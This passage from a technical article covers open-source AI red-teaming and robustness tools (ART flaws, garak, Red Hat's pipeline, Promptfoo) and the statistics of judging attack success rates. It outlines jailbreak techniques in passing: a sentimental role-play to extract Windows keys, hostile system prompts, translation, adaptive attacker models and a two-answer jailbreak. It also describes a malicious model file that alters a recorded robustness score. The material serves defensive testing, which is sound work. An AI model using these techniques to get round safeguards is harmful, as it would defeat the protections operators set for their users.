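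Even Red Hat's customers could have trouble working out whether the flaws affect them. The company's page on CVE-2026-31230 describes ART in OpenShift AI as susceptible. Its August 2026 record for CVE-2026-31228 also refers to ART "as deployed" in OpenShift AI, but marks all four listed components as not affected. Three don't contain the vulnerable code, and the fourth contains it but never runs it. The two records concern different flaws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a customer should check which components are installed before relying on the severity score.

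An engineer who only calls ART's attacks from a Python script doesn't run the Kubeflow component, so they shouldn't be exposed to these three flaws. The script could still open an untrusted model file unsafely.

### No confirmed fix by July 2026

In May 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no fix or workaround from ART's developers and no known attacks using the model-file flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), an entry in its bug tracker, still listed no fixed version when it last changed on 8 July. Red Hat's entries for CVE-2026-31230, last changed on 5 July, and CVE-2026-31228, from 22 June, also listed no fixed version.

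CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-31229* nevertheless advises users to update to ART 1.21.0 or later. In June 2026, the newest version on the download tracker pepy.tech was still 1.20.1, from July 2025. A team following this advice should check that 1.21.0 exists and that it changes the three unsafe steps, since a later version could still contain them.

A new release would also take time to reach everyone. About 37% of ART downloads in the quarter before that June count were of versions older than 1.20.1. This suggests that many pipelines stay on a fixed old version, but it isn't the share of users who were behind, because the figure includes automated pipelines that may download the same version on every run. Teams that can't wait for a release can remove the Kubeflow component or correct the unsafe lines in their own copy.

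### Why an untrusted model needs its own machine

To protect against CVE-2026-31230, Red Hat suggests letting only trusted users create or change pipelines. This addresses the text flaws but not a malicious model file that arrives through the normal route.

Suppose a company buys image classifiers from several suppliers and tests each one before use. Its test machine can read the company's private test images and write to the storage where it keeps all approved models. One supplier's model file contains hidden code. When the pipeline opens the file, the code can copy the test images, replace another supplier's model, or change the recorded robust accuracy from 41% to 71% so the model passes the gate. The changed score may be the hardest to notice, because the company would see a normal test with a good result.

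Scanning the file for suspicious instructions helps, but a scanner can miss some, so it is safer to assume the file may be malicious and limit what it can reach. The company can open it on a temporary machine with no internet connection, passwords or write access to the model store, and delete the machine after the test. A separate machine should hold the correct labels and calculate the score from the model's predictions, so that code inside the model file can't copy the answers.

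A container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, is a good start but may not be enough. GCVE's *RHSA-2025:22759*, a security advisory for OpenShift AI, describes a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its intended folder and into the container's system directories. An attacker could use this to gain more privileges inside the container or keep access to it. If the container holds the password to the model store, the attacker may not need to break out of the container to reach the models.

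This precaution applies to any tool that loads models from outside, including the backdoor scanners for downloaded models. A scanner that opens a model file unsafely can give an attacker access before it starts checking for triggers.

### Which robustness tools still receive updates

A fix also needs someone to write it. Owotogbe and colleagues examined how well developers maintain open-source robustness tools. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and found another 334 candidates by searching GitHub with 43 terms. After excluding tutorials, code for single papers and other unsuitable projects, they kept 17 of the candidates, for a total of 28 tools.

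A tool counted as active if its main branch had received at least one commit, or recorded code change, in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools met this test: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of one, PromptBench, had archived it, making it read-only.

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that inactive tools may still be usable. A mature library may need few changes, and developers may be working on another branch or in private. The number of tools counted as active also depends on the cutoff. Six of the 22 inactive tools had their last commit in 2025, so accepting any commit since the start of that year would have raised the number of active tools from five to 11.

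But the inactive group includes several libraries that researchers and companies still use. Of the six libraries in AttackBench, four (CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and TorchAttacks) were inactive, ART was active, and AdvLib wasn't in the sample. The last commit to TorchAttacks was in 2023, before AttackBench appeared, so the errors the benchmark found in the library were presumably still in its main version in January 2026.

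Popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is still maintained. CleverHans had the most GitHub stars (a form of bookmark) of any tool in the study, at 6,402, but its last commit was in 2023. Stars accumulate over the years, and people rarely remove them when development stops.

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a typical tool stays active. They couldn't simply average the lifetimes of the inactive tools, because this would leave out the tools that were still going. They used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for such incomplete data:

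S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here S(t) is the estimated share of tools still active at age t. The product covers every age up to t at which a tool became inactive. For each of those ages, dᵢ is the number of tools that became inactive and nᵢ is the number still active and under observation just before.

In an invented example, three of five tools became inactive at ages one, two and four, and the other two are still active at ages three and five.

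| Age in years | What happens | Tools observed just before | Estimated share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One becomes inactive | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | One becomes inactive | 4 | 60% |
| 3 | Data end for one active tool | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | One becomes inactive | 2 | 30% |

The estimated share first falls to half or less at age four, so the median is four years. Using only the three inactive tools would have given a median of two years.

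The 27 unarchived tools stayed active for a median of 3.39 years. An estimated 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five. One passage of the paper gives the median as 2.89 years. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably measures the time to the last commit, while the higher one includes the 180 days without commits after which a tool counts as inactive. Either way, development of a typical tool stops after about three years, which is shorter than the service life of many products that might depend on it.

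Testing with two different implementations, as advised, makes the problem worse. If two new tools each independently have a 30% chance of being active after five years, the chance that both will be is only 9%. The team still benefits from a second implementation, but it should expect to maintain or replace at least one of them.

### Is ART itself slowing down?

ART was the largest of the five active projects, with 109 contributors over its lifetime, and the Linux Foundation backs it. Yet work on it seems to have slowed. Owotogbe and colleagues list 296 of the code changes proposed in 2021 as closed and 44 as still open, compared with 60 closed and 48 open for 2024. ART's developers also took 173 days on average to close an issue (GitHub's term for a reported bug or request), while the other four active tools all averaged less than 52 days. However, ART had far more issues to deal with (903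 closed ones in the data), and an average over all of them is a poor guide to how fast its developers would fix a serious security flaw.

In June 2026, OpenTrain, a website that tracks code for research papers, listed the last change to ART's repository as 12 December 2025. If that is right and no commit followed, ART became inactive under the 180-day rule around 10 June, a month after the three flaws became public. OpenTrain's summary is automated and is not proof, but a team that relies on ART should check the commit history before assuming that someone else will fix its problems.

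Much of the upkeep has little to do with new attacks. When Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' reported issues and proposed changes for maintenance terms, "changelog" appeared in 530 of them and "API" (the functions through which programs call each other) in 320. Half of the closed API items took less than five days to resolve, but the average was 54 days because a few stayed open for very long. A new PyTorch version can break a robustness test even if the attack and the model haven't changed.

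This is a reason for a team to freeze its software versions, but security flaws are a reason to update them. The team can do both by keeping the old test environment in an isolated container for comparison with past results and also running each model in an updated environment. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version or commit, the framework version, all dependencies, the test settings and the date. They also suggest noting the tool's maintenance status and planning for its replacement. Recording only "tested with ART" would not be enough to repeat the test or tell whether a flaw discovered later affected it.

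The tools also have gaps in what they test, which updates can't fill. According to the study, 89.1% of the attacks that the 28 tools support are evasion attacks, and the rest include poisoning, backdoors and model extraction. Only three tools mainly target large language models. The sample is incomplete and probably undercounts chatbot scanners, because the search began with older robustness libraries and took its terms from their documentation. Still, a company that builds its pipeline from these libraries will find it much easier to test for altered images than for poisoned data.

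## garak: scanning a language model and judging its answers

Most of the tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined were built to make small numerical changes to an input, which is the wrong test for most chatbots. An image test limits the size of the change to ε so that a person would still recognize the altered picture as, for example, a stop sign. Someone attacking a chatbot usually doesn't need to hide the change from anyone, so such a limit makes little sense. Image tests are still useful for chatbots that accept pictures.

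Chatbot testers instead write hostile messages and judge the replies. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out that attacks on language models are mostly linguistic, so anyone with internet access and a decent command of language is a potential attacker. They add that a failure in one context may be harmless in another. Stock tips might be fine from a general assistant but break the rules for a bank's chatbot, so the tester has to know the operator's rules before judging a reply.

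Scanners automate both the attacks and the judging of answers. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found the same basic design in four scanners. Each has a collection of attacks, and each attack comes with an evaluator that judges the model's answers. The attack prompts can come from a fixed list, or a second language model can write them during the test. The evaluator can be a fixed rule or a language model.

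### How a garak scan works

garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. Its developers modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends data to the computers on a network and analyses what comes back. A scan has five steps:

1. A generator connects garak to the target. This can be a model on the tester's own machine, a commercial model or a complete application.
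2. A probe supplies the attack prompts. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness.
3. A buff, if the tester wants one, varies the prompts, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encoding them.
4. One or more detectors judge each reply. A "hit" is a reply that shows the weakness, and a "pass" is one that doesn't.
5. garak counts the hits and writes a report.

"Detector" is garak's word for an evaluator. The parts that garak itself calls evaluators only turn the detectors' verdicts into scores.

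The report includes a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a shorter log of the hits, and a summary page. The full log is the most useful of the three for repeated testing, because a team that later improves a detector can run the new version on old replies.

By default, garak runs all its active probes and asks for five replies to each prompt. According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, its probes often produce tens of thousands of replies. At two seconds each, 20,000 replies would take about 11 hours if garak requested them one at a time, so a full scan belongs in the scheduled tests. For a per-change test, the team can select a few probes by name.

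### One probe from start to finish

Chatbots that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and upload malware under it. The next developer who follows the chatbot's advice will install the malware. garak has a probe for this weakness, and its prompts don't need to ask for anything harmful.

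Suppose the probe sends 20 ordinary programming requests, one of which asks for code to convert a recipe from cups to grams. One reply imports a package called "cupstograms". The detector looks for that name on PyPI, doesn't find it and records a hit. The model gives five replies to each request, making 100 replies. If seven are hits, the report gives a failure rate of 7%.

The detector can produce both false positives and false negatives. If a company's coding assistant correctly recommended an internal package that isn't on PyPI, the detector would count a hit. False negatives are more worrying, because once an attacker has registered "cupstograms", a detector that only checks whether the name exists will pass the reply. A scheduled test could then show the failure rate falling just as the risk becomes real. A team can guard against this by keeping the invented names from earlier scans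 and checking whether any have since appeared on PyPI.

### Three ways to score the same replies

The 7% is a share of replies. garak's *Reporting* also describes hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over all prompts. If the seven hits came from three of the 20 requests, hit@5 is 3/20, or 15%. For a prompt with n replies and c hits, the usual estimate for a smaller k is

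1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With one hit in five replies, for example, 4 of the 10 possible pairs include the hit, so hit@2 is 40%.

garak also compares the target with a set of recent models. The comparison is a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the target's pass rate lies above or below the average for the set. Suppose the other models pass 40% of the time on some probe, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A target that passes 61% of the time has a Z-score of +1.4, which garak's *Calibration* classes as much better than average, although 39% of the replies were failures.

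A relative score helps in choosing between models, but it makes a poor release gate. The developers replace the comparison models from time to time, and an unchanged target can then get a different Z-score.

### What garak had added by late 2026

Version 0.18.0 was current in early December 2026. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes and can test anything from a bare model to an application with tools and guardrails (filters around the model). The page's December 2024 edition listed 20 families of probes, none of them for agents, images or sound. The newer page lists families for all three and for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Testers can also select probes by the risk they address, using published lists such as the OWASP Top 10 for language models.

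A larger change separates the technique of an attack from its aim, which garak calls the intent. In one of garak's role-plays, the user says that a dead uncle used to reminisce about Windows activation codes at bedtime, and asks the chatbot to sing about them. The technique is the sentimental story, and the intent is to get a product key. Testers can then combine 10 techniques with 40 intents in 400 ways without writing 400 separate probes.

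This approach, context-aware scanning, also involves asking for the unwanted behaviour without any attack technique, to see whether the technique made a difference. That would help with the problem in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, where an old model often complied without a jailbreak. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. Some intents had no detector yet, so the fact that an intent is listed doesn't mean garak can test it.

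Upgrading garak can also make new results hard to compare with old ones. By default, garak requested ten replies to each prompt in late 2024, but it now requests five. If an attack works on 5% of tries, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 23% in five. A team that counts the prompts with at least one success would see a large apparent improvement in a model that hadn't changed. Some command options have also been renamed, so scripts from 2024 may need editing.

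### Red Hat's pipeline as a scheduled test

Red Hat has built garak into its AI platform. *How EvalHub manages two-layer Kubernetes control planes* (Caban Babilonia, Danciu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation in production as continuous work that includes scheduling and tracking. Red Hat says a single request to EvalHub, its system for running such evaluations, can start the whole garak workflow. A scheduler could send that request every night, and Red Hat's *Managing pipeline runs* describes pipelines that repeat at intervals or at set times.

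Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a workflow in which a language model first writes test prompts for eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. A company using the pipeline can add its own categories. In Red Hat's example, a bank doesn't want its chatbot to give investment advice or discuss executives' pay. The pipeline sends each prompt to the target model unchanged, then tries increasingly aggressive attacks using the prompts the target has refused so far. A separate judge model decides whether the target complied.

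An invented run with 100 prompts could look like this:

| Attack | Prompts tried | Successes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Hostile system prompt | 90 | 27 | 37% |
| Variations on the hostile system prompt | 63 | 9 | 46% |
| Translation into Chinese | 54 | 4 | 50% |
| Attacker model that adapts its prompts to the replies | 50 | 15 | 65% |

The attack success rate is 65%, counting every prompt that worked with any attack. Translation was tried only on the 54 prompts that had survived every earlier attack, and it worked on 4 of them. It might have worked on many of the other 46, so this low rate may understate its strength.

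Of the 65 successes, 36 used an attack that replaces the system prompt, which a customer typing in a bank's chat window normally can't do. Some of those 36 prompts might also have worked with translation or the attacker model, but the pipeline stopped testing each one after its first success. A team worried only about attacks from customers should run the tests without the system-prompt attacks.

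The workflow begins by writing prompts, so a small change in the score from one night to the next may come from different prompts. If the target returns an HTTP error, the pipeline counts the prompt as refused. That is reasonable when a guardrail blocks a request this way, but a server that was broken all night would also get a perfect score of 0%. A gate should also check how many requests ended in errors.

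Red Hat calls the feature a Technology Preview and doesn't recommend it for production. According to SecurityBrief, Red Hat already publishes garak scores for evaluated models in its catalogue. Those scores can help a company choose a model, but they can't cover the system prompt, documents and tools that the company adds later.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

All of these numbers depend on the evaluators, which often made mistakes in the first detailed comparison of scanners. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran that comparison in the second half of 2024, testing garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. Giskard, from a company of the same name, generates attacks tailored to the user's description of an application. PyRIT is Microsoft's tool for red teams. CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly checks whether models write insecure or malicious code.

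The researchers ran roughly 5,000 prompts from the four scanners against four models. They also labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. The reported success rates for jailbreaks varied enormously:

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
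| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

A company testing Command R could have reported a jailbreak rate of 8% or 73%, depending on its scanner. The scanners also disagreed on which model was weakest. Much of the difference must come from the attacks, since each scanner used its own, but the evaluators added to it.

In the worst case, garak's evaluators had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The margin of error in that case was 26 percentage points, more than the 23% success rate garak reported. Brokman and colleagues found that the model-based evaluators of PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable, and that PyRIT's were the best.

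The ranking of those two is less certain than the published margins suggest. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.1% for a PyRIT attack with only 20 prompts, where one wrong verdict would normally shift the result by several points. These may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case PyRIT's lead could disappear.

The comparison also used tool versions that are long out of date, such as garak 0.9, and all four target models are now old. It is still useful for its examples of how evaluators go wrong.

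### How keyword evaluators fail

A keyword evaluator searches the reply for certain words. It is fast, needs little compute, and always returns the same verdict on the same text, and anyone can see the reason for it. This makes it attractive for tests that run on every change.

But the words in an answer don't always show whether an attack succeeded. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a jailbreak told the model to play a character without morals, and the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. The evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. In another example, garak checked for a character's name followed by a colon. The model adopted the character but left out the colon, so garak missed the successful attack.

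Keyword evaluators can also raise false alarms when a model quotes the attacker's phrase while refusing. garak includes a dummy target, meant for trying out new code, that repeats every prompt. A team could use it to find detectors with this problem.

A keyword that works for judging one version of a model's answers may not work for the next. Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time both before and after an update, and that the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks. It detects 90% of successful attacks before the update, but only 60% afterwards because the new version words its answers differently. The reported success rate therefore drops from 22% to 16%. If the test fails any model with a reported rate above 20%, the old version fails and the new one passes, even though attacks succeed just as often.

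### How model-based evaluators fail

A model-based evaluator can distinguish "unethical" in a boast from "unethical" in a refusal. It can also explain its decision, which makes mistakes easier to find. But it costs more to run, and its verdict depends on how it interprets its instructions.

In one of the 2024 examples, a jailbreak prompt requested two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The model refused in the first answer and gave advice on hiding one's online activity in the second. The evaluator identified the advice but classified the whole reply as safe because it contained a refusal.

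In another example, the target correctly refused to explain how to break into a school's computers, but the evaluator wrongly marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way for users to report problems. This was one of the requirements for a good reply that Giskard had used a language model to write.

A more capable evaluator would probably get the two-answer case right. It might still fail the school case, because the requirement was faulty and a better model could apply it even more strictly. Testers therefore still need to check the evaluator's requirements when they use a better model.

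### How reliable are evaluators now?

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the error rates from that year probably overstate the problem for a good model-based evaluator today. This applies less to keyword evaluators, which don't improve when language models do. Neither kind has a single current error rate. In Red Hat's pipeline, for example, the user chooses the judge model, and accuracy will depend on that model, its instructions and the kind of attack.

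Chouldechova and colleagues showed in 2026 that an evaluator's mistakes can also favour one system over another. There are signs of this in the 2024 data, where the margin of error for one group of garak's attacks was 13 points on GPT-4o and twice that on Command R.

The pipeline's judge also reports its own confidence as a percentage, and by default the pipeline accepts only verdicts with at least 70%. This can filter out some doubtful cases, but the judge can report 95% confidence in a wrong verdict, so the team still has to compare a sample of verdicts with human labels.

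garak's developers have started to measure their detectors in this way. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they test detectors on labelled replies and calculate two figures. Precision is the share of reported hits that are real, and recall is the share of real hits that the detector finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

garak calls a score above 0.8 excellent. But the score depends on how common real hits are in the labelled data. Take a detector that judges 85% of real hits and 85% of harmless replies correctly. If half the replies are hits, its precision is 85% and its F1 score is 0.85. If only 5% are hits, as might be the case with a well-defended chatbot, fewer than one in four of its alarms is real. The F1 score is then 0.36, which garak calls poor, although the detector is the same.

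These tests don't cover every detector. Some of the labels come from language models, so a high score may partly reflect a detector's agreement with another model.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If the team knows its evaluator's error rates, it can correct the reported success rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that the evaluator correctly counts as failed. Solving the first section's formula for the true success rate gives

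true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. For illustration, take a sensitivity of 0.63, which is what a 37% error rate would mean if all the errors were missed successes, and assume a specificity of 0.95. An observed rate of 20% then becomes

(0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.58

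or about 26%. Other observed rates change as follows:

| Observed success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | Below zero |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 60% |

With these error rates, the correction raises rates above about 12%, where missed successes outnumber false alarms, and lowers rates below that, where false alarms outnumber missed successes. A negative result means the observed rate is lower than false alarms alone should produce, either because of chance in the sample or because the assumed specificity is too low.

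The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the specificity were 0.99 rather than 0.95, an observed rate of 10% would be corrected to 15% instead of 9%. The team should measure both error rates on replies from its own system, and again after a major update. garak can include detector errors in its confidence intervals, but it treats a detector as perfect if it has no measurements for it. The interval may then be narrow only because there were many replies.

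The formula applies to a share of replies, not to hit@k or Red Hat's success rate, which count a prompt as unsafe after a single hit. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals and its errors are independent, a prompt that gets 20 refusals has a 33% chance of being counted as unsafe. Missed successes matter less, because a judge that recognises only 63% of successes will still catch at least one of three about 95% of the time. For these measures, a person should check the hits before anyone blocks a release because of them.

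## Promptfoo: attack tests that can block a release

A garak scan ends in a report, and someone then has to decide what to do about it. With Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, a team can test every proposed change and automatically stop the release if too many tests fail. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company behind it in 2024, and they write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool.

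### From a configuration file to a blocked release

The team describes its tests in a text file, which it can keep next to the application's code. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists what goes into the file. For the bank's chatbot it might look like this:

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The system to attack | The web address of a test copy of the chatbot |
| Plugins | The kinds of weakness to look for | Revealing another customer's data |
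| Strategies | How to deliver each attack | As written, in an encoding, or over several turns |
| Purpose | What the application does and for whom | Answers customers' questions about their own accounts |
| Grading rules | What counts as a failure | Naming a fund passes; recommending one fails |

A plugin can also be a rule written in plain language, such as a ban on refunds after the published deadline. Promptfoo generates attacks for each rule and reports the results separately. The team can repeat the tests for different users, such as an ordinary customer and an administrator.

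A language model uses the stated purpose to write the attacks, by default five per plugin. Promptfoo sends them to the target, and a model grades the replies. One command does all of this, but Promptfoo also has separate commands for writing the attacks and running them. Tests that run on every change should use the separate commands, so that the team can write the attacks once, save them to a file and run the same attacks against every version.

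A build server, the computer that tests each proposed code change, runs the file automatically. In Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, the tests start when a developer proposes a change to a prompt. Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* adds a before-and-after comparison of the answers next to the proposed change.

The gate depends on the test command's exit code, and the server treats any code except zero as a failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the command returns 100 if the pass rate is below a set limit. The default limit is 100%, so one failed test blocks the change. The integration guide also has a script for a gate at 95%.

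Teams that copy these examples should change a few things. The sample trigger starts the tests only when the prompts or the configuration file change, so giving the chatbot a new tool wouldn't start them. The 95% script leaves errors out of the pass rate, so if 90 of 100 tests time out and the other ten pass, it calculates a rate of 100%. The team also has to lower the default pass-rate limit. Otherwise, a single failed test makes the test command return exit code 100, and many servers stop there without running the script.

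A single pass rate can also hide a total failure in one category, so serious weaknesses need their own limits. Suppose the bank uses 60 plugins with five attacks each. If the chatbot reveals other customers' data in all five attacks designed to extract it, but passes every other test, it scores 295 out of 300, or 98.3%, and still meets the 95% threshold for release.

Promptfoo's guide schedules its sample red-team scans once a day rather than on every change, so in practice a full scan belongs with the scheduled tests. The saved attacks can still run on every change. The team should turn off the cache for both, because it reuses the model's stored answers to save money. A test may then grade old answers and miss an unannounced update by the model's provider.

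### A tool owned by one of the companies it tests

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. By April, Promptfoo's project page described it as part of OpenAI. The code was still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

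OpenAI has since made Promptfoo more central to its business. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. In *Red teaming*, OpenAI offers large customers a managed service and directs everyone else to the open-source tool.

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which is a concern because companies use the tool to test rivals' models. Promptfoo's integration guide has an example that runs the same tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* pointed out that developers had adopted Promptfoo on the premise that it didn't belong to any one vendor. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting many providers.

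By default, Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model both to write the attacks and to grade the replies, which could favour one developer without anyone intending it. This design choice doesn't prove bias, but the attacks might suit some targets better than others. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite research showing that models acting as judges tend to prefer their own output. It is unclear how much this preference affects security verdicts, where the judge only has to decide whether an attack worked.

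Anyone can inspect Promptfoo's openly licensed code, but by default the attacks come from a remote service, which its owner can change without releasing a new version of the tool. Users can switch the service off, though Promptfoo warns that this may lower the quality of the attacks. They can also use another company's model to write the attacks, but the documentation warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases.

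The ownership matters less when the bank tests two versions of a chatbot built on the same model, because any bias probably affects both about equally. If the bank is deciding whether to move from an OpenAI model to a competitor's, it should run the same saved attacks on both, have a second company's model grade the replies as well, and have a person check the cases where the two graders disagree.

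Development has continued since the sale. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a release on 25 October and a code change on 9 November. It also lists the open-source edition as free for up to 10,000 probes a month, which is enough for about 33 runs of 300 single-message attacks.

### The same attack can fail once and then succeed

Unlike a program that adds up invoices, a chatbot can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. One different word near the start can turn a refusal into an answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks an unlikely token.

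An attack on a chatbot therefore has a probability of success, and a test can only estimate it. If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance that n tries all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at a 1% success rate, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound, but the approximation is too rough for Promptfoo's default of five attacks per plugin. With five attempts, the exact bound is 45%, so five failures don't rule out an attack that works almost half the time.

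The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a weakness. If a weakness appears in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Comparing two versions takes far more attempts, because both results are uncertain. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

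attempts. The 1.96 is for 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real. To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 4%, the team needs about 1,140 attempts per version. To tell 2% from 3% it needs about 3,800, but about 200 are enough to tell 10% from 20%. At two seconds per attempt, one after another, 300 attempts take ten minutes and 1,140 take 38. A team can detect a collapse in security on every change, but a doubling from 2% to 4% is a job for the scheduled tests.

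Attackers have the arithmetic on their side. An attack that works once in a thousand tries will get through a test of 300 attempts without a success 74% of the time. Someone who tries it 1,000 times will succeed with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰

or 63%. A script can make 1,000 tries in an afternoon.

### What independent draws leave out

All of these figures assume independent draws, where every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects the next. Test suites often break this assumption. Suppose the 300 attempts are really 30 prompts, each sent ten times. If the chatbot nearly always reacts the same way to the same prompt, the team has learned about only 30 prompts, and the upper bound for prompts of that kind is closer to 10% than to 1%. Cached answers add no new draws at all.

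Real attackers also break the assumption, usually to their own advantage, because they learn from each refusal. Suppose an attacker starts with a success rate of 0.1% per try and doubles it after every 100 tries. After 400 tries, the chance of at least one success is 78%, compared with 33% for an attacker who learns nothing. Attackers also share what works, so the next person may start with a prompt that succeeds half the time. But an operator who blocks accounts after repeated attacks can stop an attacker long before the thousandth try.

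Promptfoo imitates some of this learning. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop in which each follow-up attack draws on the earlier ones, until one succeeds or the tool reaches its limit. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but the team has to apply the formulas to the number of goals, not messages, because ten follow-ups to one request form a single attempt to reach a goal.

### When two success rates can be compared

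Even with enough attempts, two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate soundly measures its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical trial. A trial should not compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one. The comparison in the first section, of 392 answers per request with a single answer, has the same flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the researchers who made that comparison could have used the 500 steps over which the established method built its attack. They could have tried the prompts from 392 of those steps and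 counted a request as a success if any of those prompts worked.

They repeated part of the experiment to find out where the high rate came from. They put the same 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models at 49 settings for randomness, and collected 49 answers to each request at every setting. When they counted each answer separately, the success rate stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with the temperature.

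An invented example with 100 requests shows how this can happen. With little randomness, 20 requests might always succeed and the other 80 never, so 20% succeed whether each is tried once or 49 times. With more randomness, every request might succeed 20% of the time. The success rate for single tries is still 20%, but almost every request now succeeds at least once in 49 tries. A team that raises its chatbot's temperature could therefore see no difference in a test with one try per attack, even though the risk from a persistent attacker is much higher.

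Measurement validity depends partly on whether the test prompts ask for things the operator forbids, and partly on the evaluator. Evaluator errors can reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based evaluator, but 64% and 36% with a model-based one.

A release gate should test the old and new versions with the same attacks, the same number of tries and the same evaluator. If any of these changes, the team should test the old version again. It should also save every prompt, reply and verdict, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences like these are often impossible to correct for afterwards without detailed logs.

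### Four rules for a gate

A gate can block a harmless change (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Four possible rules differ in which mistake they lead to more often.

Suppose the bank runs 300 attacks on each version. The present success rate is 2%, which the bank accepts because the successes are minor. A harmless change leaves the rate at 2%, and a harmful one doubles it to 4%. With independent draws and a perfect evaluator, the rules perform as follows:

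| Rule | Blocks the change if | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 3% | 10 or more attacks succeed | 8% | 24% |
| No worse than the last version | More attacks succeed than last time | 44% | 9% |
| Not significantly worse than the last version | The increase is too large to put down to chance | About 2.5% | About 70% |
| No repeat of a known failure | A saved attack works again | None, if the earlier fixes hold | Every weakness not on the list |

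The absolute limit is the easiest to explain and does reasonably well here, but only because 3% happens to lie between the two failure rates. Promptfoo's default, which allows no failures, would block 99.8% of the harmless changes. Its 95% gate would block almost none of them but would let through 85% of the harmful ones, because a failure rate of 4% is within its 5% limit. A team should therefore set the limit with its present failure rate in mind.

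Requiring each version to score no worse than the last blocks nearly half of all harmless changes. Two versions with the same true rate seldom get exactly the same score, and the newer one is as likely as the older to score worse. Blocking a release only when the difference is statistically significant solves this, but 300 attempts are then too few to catch most of the harmful changes.

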